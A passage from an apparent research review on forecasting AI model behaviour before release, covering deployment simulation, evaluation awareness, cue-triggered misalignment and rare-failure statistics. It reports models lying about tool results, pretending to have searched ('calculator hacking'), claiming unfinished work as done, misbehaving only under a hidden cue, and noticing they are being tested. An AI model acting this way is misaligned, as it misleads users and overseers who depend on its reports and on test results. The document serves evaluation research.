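OpenAI's alignment evaluations correlate only weakly with one another across its existing models. The average correlation across models from o3 to GPT-5.5 is 0.107, far below Petrova and Burden's 0.54. By the formula for predicting one new situation, even the aggregate score from an unlimited number of such tests would correlate only about 0.33 with a new one. Training can thus improve many behaviours at once even when scores on one behaviour predict scores on another poorly. The correlations may be low because models from a single developer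 differ little in whatever the behaviours share and a good deal in everything else.

### Training on stories about AI

If the Assistant is a character, a model might also learn what the character is like from descriptions. *Story Imprinting* (2026) supports this, reporting that models trained on stories took on the behaviour of the characters most like an assistant. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added documents about AI systems to the initial training of models with 6.9 billion parameters. Documents about well-behaved AI cut misalignment scores from 45% to 9%, and a weaker effect remained after later training.

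The main evidence against broad transfer is OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, which reports a trial of the same kind of documents on a model about the size of o4-mini in March 2026. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents in which AIs choose well, trained another on 230,000 in which they choose badly, and left a third without this training. They then gave all three reasoning training on mathematics, coding and question answering, but no safety training.

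| Test | Difference between the copies |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions that had served as seeds for the documents | Clear, in the expected order |
| Multiple-choice questions based on an AI safety textbook | Smaller |
| Seven chat evaluations | The two document-trained copies scored about the same on five and split the other two |
| Agent evaluations | No significant difference on average |

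Even in situations close to those in the documents, the effect tended to disappear after reasoning training. On one chat evaluation, the copy trained on bad examples behaved better than the copy trained on good ones. OpenAI notes that the experiment used only one set of documents and that 340 million tokens (pieces of text) may have been too few.

These documents had little effect even though they were about AI misconduct, which is what the chat and agent tests measure. Training on health conversations reduced cheating on code, a distant subject, so distance in subject matter doesn't explain the difference. A more likely explanation is that the documents describe what some AI did, while fine-tuning and reinforcement learning act on the model's own answers. The order of training could also matter, because the documents came before the reasoning training, while Jagadeesh and colleagues mixed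 their conversations into the reinforcement learning itself. The two OpenAI studies can't separate these explanations, but they do count against a strong form of the persona hypothesis, in which any evidence about the Assistant has broad and lasting effects.

### When training breaks the link

Further training can change one behaviour much more than another that used to correlate with it. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, then tried to repair them with correct answers or secure code. Across 15 models, the harmfulness of a model's answers had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the harmful intentions it stated in a questionnaire. Repairing the trivia models lowered their score for harmful intentions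 from 0.92 to 0.09, on a scale from 0 to 1, but lowered their harmfulness only from 0.71 to 0.43, compared with an average of 0.07 for the original models. An evaluator who relied on the questionnaire would have thought the repaired models nearly harmless.

The beneficial training at OpenAI seems to have limited how far bad behaviour spread from health to other areas. When Jagadeesh and colleagues later fine-tuned that model on bad medical advice, its score on a health benchmark fell by 31 points, compared with 35 for a model that had not been through reinforcement learning. On a test of general misalignment, its score fell by only 8 points, compared with 36 for the other model. Ordinary reinforcement learning might have had the same effect, since the comparison model had received none.

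Training can also make misalignment depend on a cue. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the eight standard questions were misaligned, but the rate rose to 22.3% when the system prompt asked for answers formatted as a Python string, which resembles the training data. In another experiment, they trained a model on recipes for poisonous seafood mixed with harmless recipes for other dishes. It gave misaligned answers to 8.7% of messages about being bored on a fishing trip and to none about being bored on a road trip. Either model would have scored nearly perfectly on a test suite that lacked the relevant cue.

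How well a suite score predicts new behaviour therefore depends on how the developer raised it. By the estimate from Petrova and Burden's data, a model that scores one standard deviation higher on the suite should do about 0.73 standard deviations better on a new behaviour. This forecast is reasonable if the developer improved a cause that all the behaviours share, but if the developer only trained the model on scenarios like those in the suite, the new behaviour may not have improved at all.

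Correlations measured on past models partly reflect how developers trained those models, so a new training method can change them. To check whether they still hold, an evaluator can keep some situations secret from developers and see whether each new model improves on them as much as its suite score predicts. Developers can also write tests that resemble the worst parts of the training data, which outsiders usually can't do because they don't know what was in it.

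## Forecasts checked against deployed systems

Even the situations that a developer keeps out of training come from evaluators, whereas a released model meets whatever its users bring. The most direct way to check a forecast is to predict how often a new model will fail in real use, release the model, and count the failures. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this for models behind ChatGPT in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Their forecasts answer question (c), how often a model will misbehave, for ChatGPT's traffic as a whole.

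### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, call their method deployment simulation. It has five steps.

1. Take a random sample of the messages that users sent to the current model, keep the conversation that led up to each one, and delete everything after it.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
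4. Have a language model grade every reply for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies with a given failure is the forecast of its rate after release.
5. After release, apply the same grading instructions to the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

The researchers tracked 20 kinds of failure, including hateful content, made-up facts and lies about what a tool had returned. They used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, leaving out business accounts and conversations with attached files.

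The sample contains each kind of conversation about as often as it occurs in real use, so a plain average of the results is already weighted correctly for ChatGPT. But that average covers a very wide range of requests, so this is a forecast of one broad average from another. The clinic could not use ChatGPT's overall rate of made-up facts to predict how a model will answer its patients. It could apply the method to its own records by replaying old messages through the model it is considering.

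The researchers made forecasts before seeing the outcome only for GPT-5.4, and produced those for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect. After GPT-5.4's release, they improved the simulation and revised their forecasts for the model, but they registered the revision the day before they first looked at the results.

### Predicting rises and falls

OpenAI already had tests built from "challenging prompts", real messages that had led earlier models to misbehave. Williams and colleagues used both these tests and simulation to predict whether each of nine kinds of disallowed content would become more or less common with each release. In 13 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and the challenging prompts in seven (54%).

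Nobody knows before a release which rates will change that much. Over all 27 cases, simulation was right in 20 and the challenging prompts in 16. The challenging prompts were wrong on six of the 13 larger changes. Three of those six also concerned extremist content, where the old and new models both had a failure rate of 0.0%, so the test gave no direction. On the other ten larger changes, simulation was right nine times and the challenging prompts seven times.

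Still, whenever only one method correctly predicted a larger change, it was simulation. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, for example, the rate of help with violent wrongdoing fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000 replies. Simulation predicted a fall, but the failure rate on the challenging prompts rose from 1.8% to 4.1%. A model can get worse on the messages that earlier models handled badly while getting better on ordinary messages, which are far more common.

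Difficult prompts are an even poorer guide to how common a failure is. GPT-5.1 failed on 15.9% of the difficult prompts about hate, about 400 times the rate in real replies (0.038%). The researchers fitted a line to the results of the three earlier models to predict real failure rates from failure rates on difficult prompts. GPT-5.4 never failed on the difficult prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, so the line predicted a real rate of 0.7 per 100,000. The actual rate was 11.4 per 100,000, and simulation had predicted 12.0.

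Simulation gave the better estimate for six of the nine kinds of content. Its average advantage was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047), but this result includes a correction that the researchers made after seeing the outcomes. The advantage was not significant in the original forecasts, which were made before GPT-5.4's release.

### Predicting how common a failure will be

Across 20 kinds of failure and three releases, the 60 pairs of forecast and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Much of this correlation arises because some kinds of failure are more common than others, and these differences hardly change from one model to the next. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 both made up facts far more often than they produced extremist content, and any forecast that reflects this will correlate strongly with the outcome. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published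 rates is 0.88. Using the rates of GPT-5.2, the previous release, as the forecast would have given 0.87.

Predicting which rates will change is harder. The correlation between the forecast and actual changes from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 is only 0.39, or 0.73 excluding one failure, calculator hacking. Both figures are probably too high, because both sets of changes start from the same measured GPT-5.2 rates, and an error in one of those rates shifts the forecast and actual changes in the same direction.

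| Failures per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Claiming to have finished work when it had not | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Made-up facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Williams and colleagues had expected simulation to predict failures better than the previous release's rates did. They scored each forecast by the probability it gave to the number of failures that actually occurred. Simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 types of failure but no better on average. This score gives the most weight to common failures, and the two largest differences nearly cancelled out. Simulation correctly predicted that lies about tools would triple, but it also predicted that made-up facts would fall by half, and they rose.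 Calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining difference.

In calculator hacking, the model does arithmetic with its browser tool while behaving as though it had run a search. GPT-5.4 did this 21 times as often as forecast. A developer relying on the forecast would have expected the problem to nearly disappear, but it became three times as common.

Simulation predicted failure rates better than the previous release's rates did for eight of the 11 failures whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, and for three of the other nine. Using the old rates amounts to forecasting no change, which is bound to be less accurate when rates change more. The old rates are therefore a reasonable first estimate, and simulation is mainly useful for warning of changes.

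It can also warn of new kinds of failure. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the automated search in step 3 would have found it before that model's release. But this was the only new kind of misbehaviour the researchers knew of in these releases, and it was fairly common, so the search has had only one test, and a rather easy one.

### Where the errors came from

The researchers could trace the misses because they also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. If the replay were perfect, the failure rates would match the real ones, apart from chance. Any larger difference must come from the simulation, for instance from tools that respond differently than in the live product. They then measured the effect of changes in what users ask by comparing GPT-5.4's replies in its own users' conversations with its replies in users' conversations with GPT-5.2.

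The largest errors came mainly from the simulation. With a perfect copy of the live system, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The simulation used the right model and the right messages, but Williams and colleagues suspect that the errors arose because the software generating its replies differed slightly from the live product's. They have since fixed the mismatch.

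A company that already uses a model can run the same check before switching to another. It would replay its records through its current model and compare the resulting failure rates with those in actual use. A large gap would mean that forecasts for the new model are unreliable too.

Failure rates also change after release. For the typical failure, they varied more while one model was in use than from one model to the next, perhaps partly because OpenAI updated the models' instructions. Williams and colleagues therefore suggest sampling the most recent conversations, although their own forecasts drew on a longer period.

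Agents are harder to replay, because one session can involve hundreds of tool calls, and an unreleased model with access to live systems could do the damage the test is meant to predict. The researchers had another language model imitate the tools. This model could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only versions of online services. Given a real session and an imitation, a judge model mistook the imitation for the real one 49.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% when the imitating model lacked these aids.

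With this set-up, GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often in replayed coding sessions as it had in OpenAI staff's real sessions. This is good evidence that the replay is realistic, but weaker evidence about forecasts, because a new agent may take actions for which the old sessions offer no guide. OpenAI has kept using the method, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section of forecasts from internal coding traffic.

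### Tests that look like tests

Simulation also reduces evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its test results may not predict its behaviour in real use, even if the task closely resembles the target situation.

Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of its own sessions and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of those from real conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports 5.1% for replayed conversations. Traditional tests often contained obvious clues, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py".

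These percentages measure what the model can tell when asked. It raised the subject unprompted less often. In tests designed to reveal misalignment, GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of sessions, depending on the group of tests, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. The broader category of reasoning about how others will monitor or judge the model's work appeared in 62% to 76% of these test sessions and 0.12% of real conversations.

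A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar decisions from real use. The tests were long agent tasks containing warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use, whereas the usual worry is that models will behave better when they notice a test.

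Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the agents about the test. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. For example, an agent that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might ignore a warning that it would heed in deployment.

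The gap was largest in the models that most often misstated a test's purpose in their reasoning. A safety test could therefore rank models differently from how they would rank in real use, and those that misjudge its purpose would look worse than they are.

### Public conversations as a substitute

People outside OpenAI can't replay its private conversations, but they can use WildChat, the public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose ranking of models agreed closely with Petri's. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations through each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Their estimated failure rates differed from the real rates by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would have the lower rate of a given failure, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared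 with 50% for guessing.

Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning, which makes some kinds of deception harder to grade. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misaligned actions from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant.

In a separate comparison, Sheahan and Carroll added o3 and GPT-5, for a total of five OpenAI models, and covered 19 kinds of failure. The failure rates estimated using WildChat had a correlation of 0.65 with the real rates, and 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about 11. As with the correlation of 0.91, part of the agreement arises because some failures are common in every model and others are rare in every model. But calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 also appeared in the WildChat test at close to its real rate, even though the original conversations could not have contained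 it.

The estimates were much worse for six failures connected with agents' work, such as lying about tools or promising to continue a task in the background. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large for these six as for the other failures. A few extreme misses probably account for that figure, because the average error for all misaligned actions, including these six, was only 3.6-fold. WildChat consists mostly of short chats without tools, and estimates based on it are poor where tools matter most. The real rates came from ChatGPT, so the errors could be larger still for products built mainly around agents.

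### The user as part of the situation

These forecasts all concern the model's reply, but whether the reply helps also depends on what the user asked and does next. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues ran a randomised experiment that separates the model's medical knowledge from how much that knowledge helps users.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who develops a sudden severe headache at the cinema. For each one, they agreed on the best course of action, using a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers then asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine themselves in one or two of the scenarios, choose what to do and name the conditions they had considered. They randomly assigned each person to GPT-4o, Llama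 3, Command R+ or a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home, such as an internet search. Each group gave 600 responses.

When the models received the full scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs.

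The transcripts show that information got lost in both directions.

| | Model alone named a relevant condition | Model mentioned one while talking to a user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out necessary information. When a model did suggest a relevant condition, users often failed to include it in their answers, a failure that grading only the models' replies would have missed. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct, and users were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct ones.

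Bean and colleagues also scored the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, to check whether tests without real users could have predicted the results. The scores were largely uncorrelated with the results from real users. In several cases, models scored above 80% on the questions but the success rate with users was below 20%.

They then replaced the users with language models playing patients. These simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, but they did well in different scenarios from real people. Their choices of what to do were also much too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated users chose correctly or none did. A conversation between two models may look like the target situation, but it lacks the confused and incomplete messages that made the real task difficult.

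This is strong evidence against using exam scores for questions (b) and (c), at least for these models. Three models are too few to show whether exam scores would help a buyer choose between them. Command R+ performed worst on its own and mentioned relevant conditions most often in conversation, but the differences in conversation were small enough to be due to chance. The researchers collected their data in 2024, and newer models may be better at asking for missing details. The participants were healthy people reading about an illness, and they may describe symptoms differently from people in pain.

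*Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026) provides a partial parallel from education. Hardy and Kim had 16 models rate transcripts of mathematics lessons in American primary schools, then compared the ratings with those of trained observers and with how much the teachers' pupils had learned over the year. Models that agreed more with the observers did not agree more with the learning gains, and in many cases agreed less. Combining the ratings of several models, with more weight given to those that scored high on benchmarks of teaching knowledge, often reduced agreement with the learning gains.

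No teacher or pupil used the models, so the study does not test deployment as the medical experiment does. Estimates of a teacher's effect on learning are also noisy, and a transcript captures only part of a lesson. Hardy and Kim used generalizability theory to break down the disagreement between the models' ratings and the learning gains. The choice of model accounted for about 7% of the variation and the choice of prompt for about 2%, while interactions involving particular transcripts accounted for much more. Trying other models or prompts is therefore unlikely to fix the problem reliably.

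### Failures too rare to see in a test

Replaying conversations works for failures common enough to appear in the sample. If a model fails in a fraction p of runs, the chance that n independent runs contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n clean runs, an evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

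If the clinic replayed 2,000 patient messages and found no dangerous advice, the true rate could still be as high as 0.15%. Showing that a failure happens less than once in a million runs would take three million runs without a failure. The runs also have to be independent and come from the target situation, so rerunning the same few messages is not enough.

A search for unknown failures needs even more data, since the searchers may not recognise a new kind of failure from one example. Williams and colleagues assumed that they would reliably notice anything that occurred at least ten times in their 700,000 conversations, which let them rule out new kinds of misbehaviour above a rate of about 0.003%. By the 3/n rule, a search that never missed a case could have ruled out anything above 0.0004%. A simulation of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of containing even one case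 of a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to learn more from tests that produce no harmful replies. A prompt that produces no harmful reply in one run may still have a small chance of producing one, which they call its elicitation probability. They estimate this probability by sampling many replies or, for a specific harmful text, by reading the text's probability directly from the model. They then use the highest probabilities in a small test to predict the highest among a much larger number of prompts.

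The prediction relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Let p be a prompt's elicitation probability, and give the prompt the score

ψ = −log(−log p)

which rises as p rises. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of prompts that score above ψ is close to a straight line when ψ is high:

log(share above ψ) = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. To predict the worst of n prompts, they extend the line to the point where the share is 1/n.

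Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts therefore multiplies −log p by the same factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the tenth-highest probability is one in a million and the highest is one in 10,000. In base 10, −log p has fallen from 6 to 4, two thirds of its previous value. For the worst of 10,000 prompts, it should fall to 2.67, a probability of about 0.2%. For the worst of 100,000, it should fall to 1.78, or about 1.7%.

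Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* tested its forecasts mainly with prompts that asked Claude models for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances. It reports that when the researchers used 900 prompts to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% of forecasts for the worst prompt were that close. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been very far off.

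A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250 on average. It underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method. Before a release, underestimating the risk is more dangerous than overestimating it. The bell curve does badly because its shape depends mostly on ordinary prompts, while the risk comes from a few unusual ones.

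Risk can also build up across many ordinary prompts. If 100,000 prompts each have a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful reply, the chance of at least one such reply is 63%. Jones and colleagues calculate this total risk by combining the measured probabilities with the predicted extremes.

The method also worked when the researchers asked multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown and varied the system prompt, which tells a model what role to play. Its forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for forecasts based on the bell curve. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* acknowledges that a model's answers to such questions may not match its behaviour in more open-ended settings.

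Researchers can also study rare failures by making them more common and then correcting for the increase. Importance sampling draws replies from an altered process that produces harmful ones more often, then weights each reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered process. A reply that the altered process makes 100 times as likely counts as one hundredth of a case. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found that 1,000 such samples per prompt gave estimates close to those from 10,000 ordinary ones.

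Importance sampling reduces the number of samples needed to measure the risk of a known prompt, but somebody still has to supply the prompt. Extreme-value forecasts also depend on which prompts are supplied, because they assume that the test prompts and the real ones come from the same distribution. Attackers who adapt to the model break that assumption, as do users who find new uses for it. The forecasts also depend on only ten prompts. The researchers checked them on sets at most 1,000 times the size of the test, while a popular model answers billions of messages a day.

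Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to forecast after release. A developer could track the highest elicitation probability among real messages and use it to estimate how much longer the model can run before a serious failure becomes likely. Each forecast would then start from recent user messages and would need to extrapolate less.
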